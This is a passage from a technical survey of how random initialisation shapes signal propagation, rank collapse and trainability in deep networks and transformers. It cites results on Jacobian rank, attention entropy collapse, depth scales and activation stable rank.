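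| Rescale the branch input, subtract the mean from the branch output | 0.745 |

Centring the input slows the collapse because the accumulated spike no longer feeds back into the branch. The gradients have no comparable problem because each layer's contribution passes through the transpose of that layer's own weight matrix. No direction is therefore common to all layers, and the measured correlation between layers averaged zero.

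### How wide does a branch have to be?

In a standard feed-forward block, the first matrix expands the stream from d to m dimensions, the activation function acts there, and the second matrix contracts the result back to d. The branch's Jacobian is

W_down D W_up,

where W_up is m by d, W_down is d by m, and D again holds the derivatives. With ReLU, D keeps the rows of W_up that belong to active neurons and deletes the others. At initialisation each neuron is active with probability 1/2, so about m/2 rows survive. They can span all d directions only if m/2 is at least d. The threshold is therefore an expansion of m/d = 2. For the absolute value, which deletes nothing, it is 1.

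The surviving rows each have a positive inner product with the input, so they are not ordinary Gaussian vectors. But a Gaussian is symmetric, so this condition does not change the average square of the inner product. The rows therefore have the same second moments as a standard Gaussian vector, and the Marchenko-Pastur law holds with d directions and m/2 rows. At an expansion of 2, the smallest singular value is close to zero. The largest singular value is 5.8 times the smallest at an expansion of 4, and 3.0 times at an expansion of 8.

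The threshold is not sharp at finite size. With d = 256 and m = 512, the number of active neurons has mean 256 and standard deviation 11, so nearly half of all inputs activate fewer than the 256 needed. At the fourfold expansion common in transformers, the expected number of active neurons is 512, and 256 is 16 standard deviations below that.

For GELU and SiLU, Everett replaces the fraction of active neurons with the average squared derivative, which gives thresholds of about 2.2 and 2.6. The smallest singular values of D W_up move away from zero at roughly these thresholds. The Jacobian already has full rank with probability one as soon as m = d, because the derivatives of both functions vanish only at isolated points.

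The contraction back to d dimensions limits how much expansion can help. On the d directions that D W_up produces, W_down acts like a square Gaussian matrix, which always has some singular values close to zero. In Everett's measurements at d = 512, increasing the expansion from 4 to 32 raised the smallest eigenvalue of the expanded part from 0.09 to 0.57, but the smallest eigenvalue of the whole branch stayed near one millionth. The effective rank of the branch's Jacobian rose with expansion, to about 80 per cent of d for very wide branches.

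## What do random attention weights do to the representations of tokens?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector of d numbers. In this section, the columns of X are the vectors for the n tokens of one text, and n is the context length. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates self-attention layers with feedforward blocks. Only the attention layers mix information between tokens.

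An attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens,

aₜₛ = (W_Q xₜ)·(W_K xₛ)/√d,

where the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K are random at initialisation. The softmax function turns the scores of token t into positive weights that sum to 1, Aₜₛ = exp(aₜₛ)/Σᵤ exp(aₜᵤ). The new representation of token t is the weighted average Σₛ Aₜₛ W_V xₛ, where W_V is a third random matrix, the value matrix. If all the weights are close to 1/n, every token receives nearly the same average, and the tokens become alike.

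### Attention without skip connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a stack of attention layers alone can make tokens identical extremely fast. Their argument writes each token as a common vector plus a remainder, xₜ = x + rₜ. Adding the same number to all scores of one token does not change its softmax weights, so most of the terms in the expanded score cancel. The weights of two tokens then differ only through rₜᵀ W_QᵀW_K rₛ, which contains the remainder twice. The common vector x contributes equally to every average, so only the remainders can make two outputs differ, and this brings in a third factor. If r measures the size of the remainders, one layer gives

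r′ ≤ c r³,

where c is 4/√d times a bound on the sizes of the weight matrices. If √c·r starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. After L layers the exponent of r is 3ᴸ, so the collapse is doubly exponential in depth.

The bound is useful only if √c·r starts below 1. In the matrix norm that the theorem uses, Gaussian weights with variance 1/d make c large. At d = 512, c is at least about 58, so the theorem applies only once the tokens are nearly identical. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic and observed collapse well outside it. With random weights, near-uniform averaging is a more direct cause of the collapse.

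Adding attention heads, which are parallel attention operations with their own weights, does not prevent the collapse, because each route through the heads collapses. Feedforward blocks slow the collapse in the bound by amplifying differences between tokens. Layer normalisation cannot raise the rank. Skip connections add a route that bypasses every layer, but Dong and colleagues prove only that the differences survive for some weights, such as value matrices of zeros. They left a tight lower bound for such networks as an open problem.

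### Skip connections and the size of the branches

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) calculates how random weights affect token representations. It assumes that every attention weight is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and that the feedforward blocks are linear. Each attention layer then adds the same random transformation of the tokens' mean to every token.

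If the tokens start perpendicular and equally long, and the branches have full size, their formulas give an expected cosine between two tokens of

(2ᴸ − 1)/(2ᴸ − 1 + n)

after L blocks. For 1,000 tokens this is 0.51 after 10 blocks, 0.97 after 15 and 0.999 after 20. Scaling every branch by 1/√L instead keeps the cosine near 0.002 however deep the network is. ReLU would add its own mean spike in every feedforward block, so the tokens of an unscaled ReLU transformer align sooner.

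*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also finds that 1/√N scaling, where N is the number of layers, prevents collapse, and that dropout does too. During training, dropout sets a random share of each token's entries to zero, choosing different entries for each token. At a rate of 10 per cent, it lowers the cosine between two identical vectors from 1 to about 0.9.

Collapse also stops the attention weights from learning. If all tokens are the same vector, every weighted average of them is that vector, so changing W_Q or W_K has no effect on the output. Noci and colleagues prove that, under uniform attention, the expected squared gradients of both matrices are then zero. The gradient of the value matrix depends on the mean token and does not vanish. The three matrices can therefore have gradients of very different sizes, which may explain why transformers are usually trained with optimisers that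 adjust the step size for each weight.

### When are attention weights close to uniform?

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, drop the assumption of uniform attention and study very long texts. For tokens of normalised length, the attention scores are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation β√(ln n), where β measures the scale of the query and key weights.

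The factor √(ln n) comes from comparing the largest term in the softmax sum with the whole sum. Suppose the tokens are perpendicular, so one token's scores are independent. The sum of the n exponentials should be about n^(1+β²/2), which is n times their average. The largest of n Gaussian scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so the largest term is about n^(√2β). The two exponents differ by (β − √2)²/2, so they are equal at β = √2.

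Below that value, many terms of similar size contribute to the sum, and no single weight matters. Above it, the average depends on scores so high that n draws almost never contain one. The few largest scores that do occur then make up a share of the total that does not shrink to zero as n grows. The same transition occurs in Derrida's random energy model (1981), in which a system with random energies freezes into a few states at low temperature. If every pair of tokens has cosine similarity ρ, their scores share a component that the softmax cancels, and the threshold rises to √(2/(1 − ρ)).

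Let ω be the sum of the squares of one token's attention weights. It is 1/n for uniform weights over n tokens and 1 if a single token gets all the weight, so 1/ω is roughly the number of tokens that get substantial weight. For an infinitely long text, ω is 0 below the threshold β_c and 1 − β_c/β above it.

### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

The cosine between two tokens after an attention layer follows from ω. Suppose all tokens have length 1 and every pair has cosine ρ. Averaged over the value matrix, and up to a common factor, the inner product of two outputs is

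ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₛ AₜₛAᵤₛ,

where t and u are the two tokens. For different tokens the last sum tends to zero as the text grows, because their largest weights rarely fall in the same place. For the squared length of one output, t = u and the sum is ω. Dividing gives

ρ′ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)ω).

Below the threshold, ω is 0, so one layer raises any positive cosine to 1, which is rank collapse. Above the threshold, some differences remain, but without skip connections they soon disappear. For example, at β = 1.8, one layer raises a cosine of 0.2 to 0.67. The threshold at a cosine of 0.67 is 2.5, which is above β, so the next layer raises the cosine to 1.

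Large query and key weights cause a second failure, entropy collapse, in which each token attends mostly to a few others, determined by the random weights. For perpendicular tokens and β = 1.8, ω is 0.21, so each token effectively attends to about five tokens, regardless of the text's length. Skip connections keep the tokens distinct but do not spread out the attention.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested this with one-layer transformers that learned to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. With small initial weights, attention stayed spread over many tokens at first and the model learned. With large initial weights, the entropy of the attention weights soon fell close to zero and training failed. A learning rate five times smaller partly mitigated the problem. The transition is gradual in texts of finite length, as a simulation with 1,024 tokens showed. The theory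 is most reliable below half the threshold, which is about 0.71 for perpendicular tokens.

Small weights also have a drawback, because the gradients of W_Q and W_K tend to zero below the threshold as the text grows, even if the tokens are all different. (The printed formula for the gradient has an error in its last term, since it gives a negative squared length for perpendicular tokens above the threshold, but this doesn't affect the conclusion for small weights.) Giorlandino and Goldt explain that such networks still learn because the embeddings, the initial token vectors, receive gradients through the skip connections from the first step. Once these vectors change, pairs of tokens are no longer all equally similar, and the calculation stops applying.

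### The trainability diagram for a 60-layer BERT

A full block adds skip connections, normalisation and a feedforward part. Take normalisation after each addition, as in the language model BERT, and β below the threshold. If α is the factor that multiplies the skip and v/d is the variance of the value weights, an attention layer gives

ρ′/(1 − ρ′) = (1 + v/α²) · ρ/(1 − ρ).

Each layer therefore multiplies the odds ρ/(1 − ρ) by a constant. To keep the total growth over L layers fixed, α² must grow in proportion to L, which is equivalent to the 1/√L rule. The feedforward part then raises the cosine a little further, following the correlation recursion for fully connected layers.

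Giorlandino and Goldt iterate these updates for a 60-layer BERT-style model and draw a diagram of β and α. It shows entropy collapse at β above √2, rank collapse when β and α are both small, and a trainable region at small β and large α. Tokens become more similar with depth, so the first layer has the lowest β threshold, and they use that threshold for all layers.

To test the diagram, they trained models from all three regions for one epoch on TinyStories. The standard initialisation of a widely used software library corresponds to β ≈ 0.02, where attention is almost uniform. The models with large β had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause of any failure. The cosines in the table come from iterating the updates with the experiment's settings, starting from perpendicular tokens.

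| Layers | β | α | Predicted cosine after the last layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9995 | failed to train |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.93 | trained |
| 60 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.73 | trained |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | | failed to train |

The measured cosines at initialisation, averaged over ten networks and ten texts, were close to the predictions. The training results agree with the diagram, but they cover only a few settings and one simple data set. They suggest that tokens can be very similar at initialisation without harming training, as long as some difference remains.

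In the same theory, normalising before each branch delays rank collapse considerably. Tanh feedforward blocks in the chaotic phase can keep the cosine similarity between tokens below 1 at any depth, but Giorlandino and Goldt warn that gradients explode in this phase.

### What context length changes

*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a rank collapse that comes from longer texts rather than more layers. The rows of an attention matrix A sum to 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 1, and the corresponding eigenvector has the same value for every token. The second-largest eigenvalue determines how much of the differences between tokens remains after a layer. If the attention scores were independent with variance 1, this eigenvalue would be about 1.3/√n for n tokens, or 0.04 for 1,000 tokens. Real scores are computed from vectors with d entries and are correlated, so for Gaussian tokens the eigenvalue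 stops falling near 1/√d once n is well above d.

To fix this, *Mind the Gap* removes the equal-tokens pattern from every attention matrix. Giorlandino and Goldt study a similar change, which subtracts the average value vector over the text from each token's output. Attention then no longer raises the cosine between tokens. In a preliminary experiment, a 30-layer model with this change trained on TinyStories in a setting where the ordinary model failed. With this change and small β, the output of attention tends to zero as the text grows, so the layer initially does little more than pass its input through.

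Most of these calculations let every token draw on the whole text. Language models that generate text are causal, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore averages only itself, and other early tokens average over few others. In 50-layer causal networks with texts of about 200 tokens, Giorlandino and Goldt found that the cosines among the last 50 tokens followed the theory, but those among the first 50 did not. Rank collapse in a causal model can therefore affect the end of a long text while the tokens at the beginning remain different from one another.

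### How the scales should depend on depth, width and heads

Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, derive a continuous limit for deep attention-only networks in which every layer and head has its own random weights. Each layer averages the outputs of H heads, multiplies the average by a step size η, adds it to the token and rescales the token to length 1. Giving the value weights variance 1/d removes the width from the size of each step. The accumulated effect of L layers then depends on

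t = η²L/H.

The ratio contains H because the random outputs of different heads partly cancel when averaged. To keep the effect of depth fixed, η should therefore be proportional to √(H/L). With a step size of 1/L, t would tend to zero as the network gets deeper, and the tokens would hardly change.

Tokens collapse even when the layers are independent, because all tokens in a layer share the same random matrices. When attention is nearly uniform and d is large, the average cosine u between tokens obeys the logistic equation du/dt = u(1 − u), so the odds u/(1 − u) grow by a factor of eᵗ over time t. This is the many-layer version of the odds rule for BERT, with η²/H in place of v/α².

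Uneven attention slows the collapse. If every pair of tokens has the same cosine, the growth rate in long texts is multiplied by about 1 − ω, so very sharp attention almost stops the collapse. Koubbi and colleagues prove that in one limit two tokens barely move relative to each other until t is of order d. Their theorem assumes infinitely many tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere, and scores multiplied by a factor much larger than d². At any realistic context length, such scores would put each token's attention on a single other token, which is entropy collapse. Together, the two papers are therefore a reason to use small query and key weights, with branches small enough for the depth. Keeping the scale β fixed as texts get longer requires a query and key variance proportional to √(ln n)/d.

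### Why a bounded stable rank is a different claim from collapse

Davis and Drusvyatskiy bound the stable rank of a transformer's token matrices at Gaussian initialisation. The embedding table holds one random vector for each vocabulary entry. If the most common token makes up a fraction p of the text, then pn of the n columns of X are copies of one vector, and that vector's direction holds at least about a fraction p of the energy. The stable rank of X is therefore at most about 1/p. In the training run of a small GPT model, 1/p was about 26, so the most common token made up roughly 4 per cent of the text.

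After the embeddings, the bound on stable rank depends on where in the block the activations are taken. The ReLU activations inside the feedforward parts have stable rank at most 2π at any depth. The spike from their mean gives π in the limit, and the proof doubles this to allow for finite width. For the normalised states that enter the attention and feedforward parts of layer ℓ, the bound is C(1 + ℓ)², where C is an unspecified constant. This bound is quadratic because the proof lets the ratio between the squared lengths of the longest and shortest tokens grow linearly with depth, and the ratio enters the bound twice. The theorem requires d to be at least of order L² ln n, but it does not require uniform attention. The bounds themselves do not contain the width or the context length.

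All of these are upper limits. A network whose tokens have completely collapsed satisfies them with a stable rank of 1, but the limits don't prove that collapse happens. The limit for the hidden states loosens with depth, even though the tokens typically become more alike.

Tokens can also remain easy to tell apart when the stable rank is low, as the perpendicular inputs do after one wide ReLU layer. For n tokens of equal norm with a common cosine ρ, the stable rank is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), or about 1/ρ for long texts. In rank collapse, the share of the energy that distinguishes the tokens, 1 − ρ, goes to zero.

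Near the end of that process, the stable rank can be almost the same in a model that trains and one that does not. In the 60-layer experiments, the predicted cosines give the final token representations a stable rank of about 1.07 in the model with α = 1.5, which trained, and about 1.0005 in the model with α = 1, which did not. The share of energy that distinguishes the tokens differs much more, at 7 per cent and 0.05 per cent respectively.

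## Does the geometry at initialisation decide whether a deep network trains?

Giorlandino and Goldt's 60-layer BERT-style model failed to train when its tokens were almost identical at initialisation, but a version whose tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.93 trained normally, so some collapse is evidently harmless. Researchers first argued that collapse should matter, then used experiments on plain, convolutional and residual networks to test which kind matters and how much is too much.

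### What a collapsed network cannot learn

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, consider a network whose lower layers send all inputs to nearly the same vector. The layers above can then give two inputs different outputs only by magnifying a tiny difference. After 100 wide ReLU layers, for example, the activations for two perpendicular inputs are 4.8 degrees apart, and the upper layers would have to stretch the distance between them 17-fold to restore the original distance.

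The layers below the collapsed part have a different problem, because their gradient passes back through that part's Jacobian. If the Jacobian is small, almost no gradient reaches them. If it isn't small, the collapsed part is nearly constant but steep, which is possible only if its slope changes erratically from point to point. Similar inputs then produce unrelated gradients, and a step that helps one of them does little for the other.

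A deep network in the chaotic phase fails in the opposite way, by sending any two distinct inputs to vectors a fixed distance apart. The upper layers' activations still differ between inputs, so these layers may memorise the labels. But the distances no longer reflect which inputs were similar, so Martens and colleagues expect such a network to generalise badly. Its gradients are also a problem. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that the gradients of two inputs grow as they propagate back to the lower layers, while their inner product shrinks.

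The argument is only that gradient descent will not find the right answers in a reasonable time if the network has collapsed. The network may still be able to represent those answers. The argument does not involve the exact rank of the activations, which can stay full throughout.

### Trainable depth as a multiple of the depth scale

The recursions for wide networks give a testable depth scale ξ, over which the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied the weight variance A from 1 to 4, kept the bias variance at 0.05, and measured training accuracy after a fixed number of steps.

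Networks learned if their depth was at most about 6ξ. In the ordered phase, that limit is 57 layers when the slope χ₁ of the correlation recursion is 0.9, and about 600 layers when it is 0.99. At a depth of 6ξ, the difference between the correlation and its final value has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The limit was similar for both data sets, different training lengths and two optimisers. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number six.

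In the ordered phase, however, gradients vanish over the same depth scale, so these maps alone cannot show whether lost correlations or vanishing gradients stop the training. Dropout separates the two effects by making even two copies of the same input drift apart, which keeps ξ finite for every choice of weights. The average gradient size can still be stable, because a single dropout mask only rescales the effective weight variance. If gradient size determined whether networks train, very deep networks near the edge of chaos should still train with dropout. But in the experiment, deleting 1 per cent of the activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the trainable region well.

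This is good evidence that gradient size isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show that 6ξ is a fixed limit, because Schoenholz and colleagues searched learning rates coarsely, and a finer search at each depth might have moved the boundary.

### Ten thousand layers

At the edge of chaos ξ is infinite, so by this rule there should be no limit on depth. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* with convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, over an image. The networks used tanh and had no skip connections or normalisation. Networks of up to 10,000 layers trained, and the number of passes through the data they needed did not depend on depth. The deepest reached 99 per cent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10.

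Starting at the edge of chaos was not enough to make very deep networks train quickly. Xiao and colleagues compared two 4,000-layer networks with the same weight variance, one with Gaussian and one with orthogonal weights. On MNIST, the Gaussian network was still below 60 per cent accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the orthogonal one reached 95 per cent after 10,000. The infinite-width recursion is the same for both, so it can't account for the difference. At a depth more than 30 times the number of channels (the values stored per image position), Gaussian weights spread the singular values of the Jacobian enormously. They also push the representations of different inputs together, as in the deep linear networks above, so the comparison does not show which effect slowed the training.

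The 10,000-layer networks also needed kernels whose initial weight was all at the centre. If the weight is instead spread evenly over the kernel, each layer averages neighbouring positions, and the differences between positions fade with depth. Networks with evenly spread orthogonal kernels still reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in every run that Xiao and colleagues let finish. But their test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers, and the deepest did only slightly better than a fully connected network. Centring the weight prevented this drop. The initial geometry therefore affected how well these networks generalised, but it did not stop them from fitting the training data.

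The extreme depth did not improve accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy levelled off somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 without shrinking the image early on, which the deep networks did to save computation.

### Training without skip connections or normalisation

Martens and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, a much harder benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, scales and shifts the input and output of each activation function by constants that depend on the network's depth and structure. The surrounding weights and biases could undo these changes, so the network can represent the same functions as before.

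The constants control how the whole network maps the cosine between two inputs to the cosine between their representations. Perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular, and the slope of the map at cosine 1 is at most 1.5. Because the map is also convex for positive cosines, inputs with a cosine of 0.5 come out with a cosine between 0.25 and 0.5. To stay within the slope limit, each layer of a plain 100-layer network can have a slope of only about 1.004, compared with 1.47 for a centred and rescaled ReLU layer.

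The experiments used variants of ResNet-101, a convolutional network with skip connections and batch normalisation, that lacked one or both of these features. An automatic procedure tuned the learning-rate schedule for each variant. The optimisers included stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and K-FAC, which rescales the gradient using an estimate of the loss function's curvature.

| Network | Training speed with K-FAC | Training speed with SGD |
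|---|---|---|
| No skips, no normalisation, standard Gaussian start | much slower than a standard ResNet | much slower than a standard ResNet |
| No skips, no normalisation, shaped | equal to a standard ResNet (slower for ReLU) | slower than a standard ResNet, faster than the unshaped network |
| Skips, no normalisation, shaped | equal to a standard ResNet | equal to a standard ResNet for ReLU and softplus |

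Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. In the first row, the stronger optimiser could not make up for a collapsed start. In the second row, SGD needed the skip connections as well as a good start. So the geometry mattered on a hard task, but it did not alone determine the training speed.

With K-FAC, the shaped networks without skips fitted the training data as fast as a ResNet but overfitted more, so their test accuracy was lower. The gap was larger with SGD, because they also fitted the training data less well. The ResNet baseline was a few points below its usual test accuracy because Martens and colleagues had left out a standard penalty on large weights and tuned for training speed. They believed that more regularisation could close the gap, and left this to later work.

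A network can have perfect initial geometry and still be unable to learn nonlinear functions in practice. Martens and colleagues give the example of the activation function ReLU(u + a) − a with a = 10¹⁰⁰. It returns u for any realistic input u, so the network is linear at initialisation and preserves every angle. To learn a nonlinear function, the network would have to undo the shift by changing its parameters by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰, which will never happen.

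A milder case is the Looks Linear method, which pairs every ReLU with a mirror image and gives the two opposite initial weights. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, the network is again exactly linear at first, but now a small change in the weights makes it nonlinear. Martens and colleagues still had trouble optimising such networks, and suspect that their linearity is too fragile. Burkholz and Dubatovka had better results with a related method, which gives a ReLU network dynamical isometry by making some of its initial weights share values. Their networks outperformed those initialised with He's rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had described distinguishing similar inputs as the biggest challenge for trainability.

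### Everett's grid of depths and weight scales

Unlike current models, the plain networks in these experiments have no skip connections or normalisation. In 2026 Everett trained fully connected residual ReLU networks of width 256 on CIFAR-10, with 12 to 384 blocks of two weight matrices each. The weight scale g ranged from 0.5 to 4, where 1 means weights of variance one over the number of inputs to a neuron. For each setting, Everett trained one network with Adam at each of a range of learning rates and took the best test accuracy.

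The networks trained in every Pre-Norm setting. Under Post-Norm, which rescales the residual stream after every addition, accuracy fell along with the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian. Where the rank was only 1 or 2 per cent of the width (about three to five directions), accuracy dropped towards the chance level of 10 per cent. A more moderate loss of rank lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

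The range of usable learning rates shrank well before accuracy fell. The table gives the largest learning rate at which a Post-Norm network reached 40 per cent accuracy, with a dash where no network did.

| Weight scale g | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – | – |
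| 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | – | – | – |

Pre-Norm networks trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the top of the range, at every depth and weight scale. The networks in the row for g = 0.5 reached at least 50 per cent accuracy at every depth when the learning rate was small enough, but at 0.001 they stopped training somewhere beyond 96 blocks. The depth at which a network appears trainable can therefore depend on how the learning rate is tuned.

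Everett concludes that the Jacobian's rank at initialisation predicts which networks train. The correlation is clear, but other things change along with the rank. Gradient size is probably not one of them, because with ReLU a Post-Norm block multiplies the average squared gradient by some factor and the rescaling then divides it by the same factor. Adam would also largely compensate for any change in gradient size.

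The representations are a more serious rival explanation, because they also collapse under Post-Norm. At g = 1, the branch contributes a third of the stream's squared length in every block, so each block changes the cosine between two inputs by a third as much as a plain ReLU layer does. In a very wide network, two inputs that started perpendicular are about 7 degrees apart after 192 blocks. Under Pre-Norm the changes get smaller with depth, and the same two inputs are still about 50 degrees apart. The grid therefore can't show whether the Jacobian or the representations stopped the deep Post-Norm networks from learning.

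### Collapsed representations that trained anyway

Another of Everett's experiments does separate them, by comparing residual networks that have one weight matrix per branch with residual networks that have two. Representations collapse to an effective rank of about 2 in the networks with one matrix per branch, but not in those with two.

Without normalisation, the one-matrix networks failed by a depth of about 50 blocks and the two-matrix networks by about 100. Growth in magnitude explains these failures better than the collapse of the representations does. At initialisation the stream grew by 0.17 powers of ten per block with one matrix and by 0.087 with two, so both had grown by a factor of between 10⁸ and 10⁹ at the depths where they failed. Normalising the branch inputs controlled the growth, and both kinds of network then trained. Their best accuracies were within one percentage point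 of each other at every depth up to 1,000 blocks, although the one-matrix representations still had a rank of about 2 at initialisation.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a network cannot give different outputs to inputs whose representations look alike. Each one-matrix block adds about 0.4 to every coordinate of the stream, whatever the input. After 512 blocks the shared part is about 200 per coordinate, while the part that depends on the input is about 1 or 2, so less than 0.01 per cent of the energy distinguishes the inputs. In the BERT-style model that failed to train, a larger share, 0.05 per cent, distinguished the tokens, so no single threshold for the similarity of representations fits both results.

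The skip connection may explain the difference. In the one-matrix network with normalised branch inputs, the running sum still contains the original input unchanged, plus a large constant that later layers can learn to subtract. The skip connection also carries differences between inputs directly to the output, which keeps the Jacobian's rank high. The BERT-style model rescaled its stream after every addition, as did the failing networks in Everett's grid. In plain networks without skips, the representation and the Jacobian tend to collapse together, so the older experiments could not have distinguished the two kinds of collapse.

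This evidence suggests that the Jacobian's rank predicts training better than the representation's rank, provided that normalisation or careful scaling controls magnitudes. However, the evidence comes from one architecture and one data set. A plain network with orthogonal weights and the absolute value as its activation function would be a cleaner test, because its Jacobian's singular values all stay at 1 while its representations collapse.

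### How much can CIFAR-10 settle?

Everett calls CIFAR-10 a coarse test because a shallow network does about as well on it as a deep one. A deep network can therefore do well on it without using its depth. Pre-Norm networks reached about 55 per cent test accuracy, the same as Schoenholz and colleagues had reported for fully connected networks ten years earlier.

The 1,000-block networks with one matrix per branch probably behaved like shallow networks, at least at the start of training. Their residual stream grows in proportion to depth while each branch sees a normalised input, so the influence of block ℓ on the Jacobian falls roughly as 1/ℓ. The sum of the squared influences therefore stays bounded however many blocks are added, and the later blocks hardly matter. CIFAR-10 requires only a shallow network, so matching accuracies at depth 1,000 are weak evidence that a collapsed representation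 does no harm on tasks that need depth.

ImageNet is a better test in this respect, and there Martens and colleagues found that the initial geometry mattered a lot for plain networks. But their method changes the representations and the Jacobian at once, so we can't tell which was responsible. Everett suggests tasks that require high-rank representations or many sequential steps of computation, and cites work on synthetic multi-step reasoning problems in which deeper transformers outperformed shallower, wider ones with at least as many parameters. Repeating the comparison of one and two matrices per branch on such a problem would test whether a network that starts with two effective directions can still learn to use a thousand blocks.

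## Do activations stay low-rank during training, and does it matter for the optimiser?

The results on random weights describe a network before training. Experiments have found that training can remove the activations' low rank, preserve it or reduce the rank further, each to some degree. The stable rank of the activations also affects how much progress an optimiser is guaranteed to make in one step.

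### Depth and rank before and after training

In 2021 Huh and colleagues compared networks before and after training. They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for networks of width 32 and depth 1 to 16, and passed 256 random inputs through each. They then scaled every representation to length 1 and measured the entropy of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. Deeper networks had lower entropy, with or without ReLU, and with Gaussian or uniform weights. For the linear networks, this is the finite-width collapse described earlier. At width 32 and depth 16, the 17th singular value is about 1/256 of the largest.

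They then trained such networks on regression problems until the training error was zero. The entropy moved towards the rank of the function that generated the targets, but deeper networks still ended with lower entropy. The networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data. The initial rank had little effect on the final rank. In linear networks, the low-rank tendency appeared under several optimisers, including random search, which uses no gradients. Huh and colleagues therefore conjecture that this tendency comes from the layered parameterisation, because a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank representations in deep networks than in shallow ones.

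In one of the paper's experiments, deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly. This could be a bias towards low rank, or the optimiser may simply have failed, as the paper acknowledges.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simplified model that treats the representations entering the last few layers as free parameters. With 16 classes, the effective rank of the average outputs per class after long training fell steadily as layers were added and rose with the scale of the initial weights. So the scale of the initial weights can influence the trained rank, even if the effect of the initial rank soon disappears.

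### Activations in a language model

Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured stable ranks while training a small GPT model from modded-NanoGPT, a public project for training such models quickly. The feedforward activations in every block kept a stable rank far below the maximum of 3,072 throughout the run. The normalised hidden states entering the attention and feedforward parts also kept a low stable rank. At Gaussian initialisation, the bound on the stable rank of ReLU feedforward activations is 2π at any depth, so a low stable rank is expected at the start, and it stayed low during training.

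Part of the reason is that the bound from the mean spike does not need random weights. The stable rank of any matrix Y is at most the average squared length of its columns divided by the squared length of the average column. An activation function that never outputs a negative number keeps the average column away from zero whatever the weights are. But the bound can change during training. If each neuron is active on at most a fraction p of the inputs, the bound is at least 1/p by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If training makes each neuron respond to only 5 per cent of the tokens, the bound is therefore at least 20 and no longer guarantees a stable rank below 20.

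The measured stable ranks don't distinguish how much of the long direction is still the mean spike from how much the network has learned. Measuring again after subtracting the mean would separate the two. The run also used the Muon optimiser, and other optimisers lead to different ranks.

### What one gradient step adds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculated how the first step of gradient descent changes a random layer. Their network has m neurons and a random readout that stays fixed during the step. The inputs are Gaussian, the activation function is centred with a nonzero linear coefficient a₁, and the numbers of inputs, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion.

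The network's output is close to zero at the start, so its error on input xⱼ is nearly the label yⱼ itself. The gradient for neuron i is then proportional to

vᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ,

where vᵢ is the neuron's readout weight. The slope σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) varies between neurons, but its average is a₁ for all of them. Replacing the slope by this average gives every neuron the same vector,

b = (a₁/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ,

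multiplied by its own vᵢ. The first update is therefore close to a matrix of rank one, and the variation in the slopes adds only a remainder with small singular values. The vector b is the label-weighted average of the inputs, so it is partly aligned with the linear component of the target function.

After the step, neuron i's weighted sum for input xⱼ has an extra term proportional to vᵢ(b·xⱼ). The factor b·xⱼ tends to be large and positive for inputs with large positive labels, because b includes xⱼ with weight yⱼ. Ba and colleagues prove that the leading eigenvector of the Gram matrix aligns with the labels, so this outlier, unlike the mean spike, carries information about them. A ReLU layer would probably have both the spike and the outlier.

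How much the outlier helps depends on the learning rate. In the paper's scaling, each weight vector starts with length about 1 and each readout weight is about 1/√m. If the learning rate stays constant as the layer widens, each weight vector moves by only about 1/√m of its length. The common direction still shows up in the weight matrix, because the m small movements along b together match the random matrix's largest singular value in size. If the learning rate grows like √m, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length.

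Ba and colleagues then fitted a readout on the updated activations by ridge regression, which penalises large readout weights. With the original random weights, such a readout cannot beat the best linear function of the inputs in this regime, because the nonlinear part of the activations acts as noise. A step with a constant learning rate improved the prediction but provably could not beat the best linear function. A step with the larger learning rate did beat it for certain targets that depend nonlinearly on a single direction of the input.

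### Where the random-weights model stops applying

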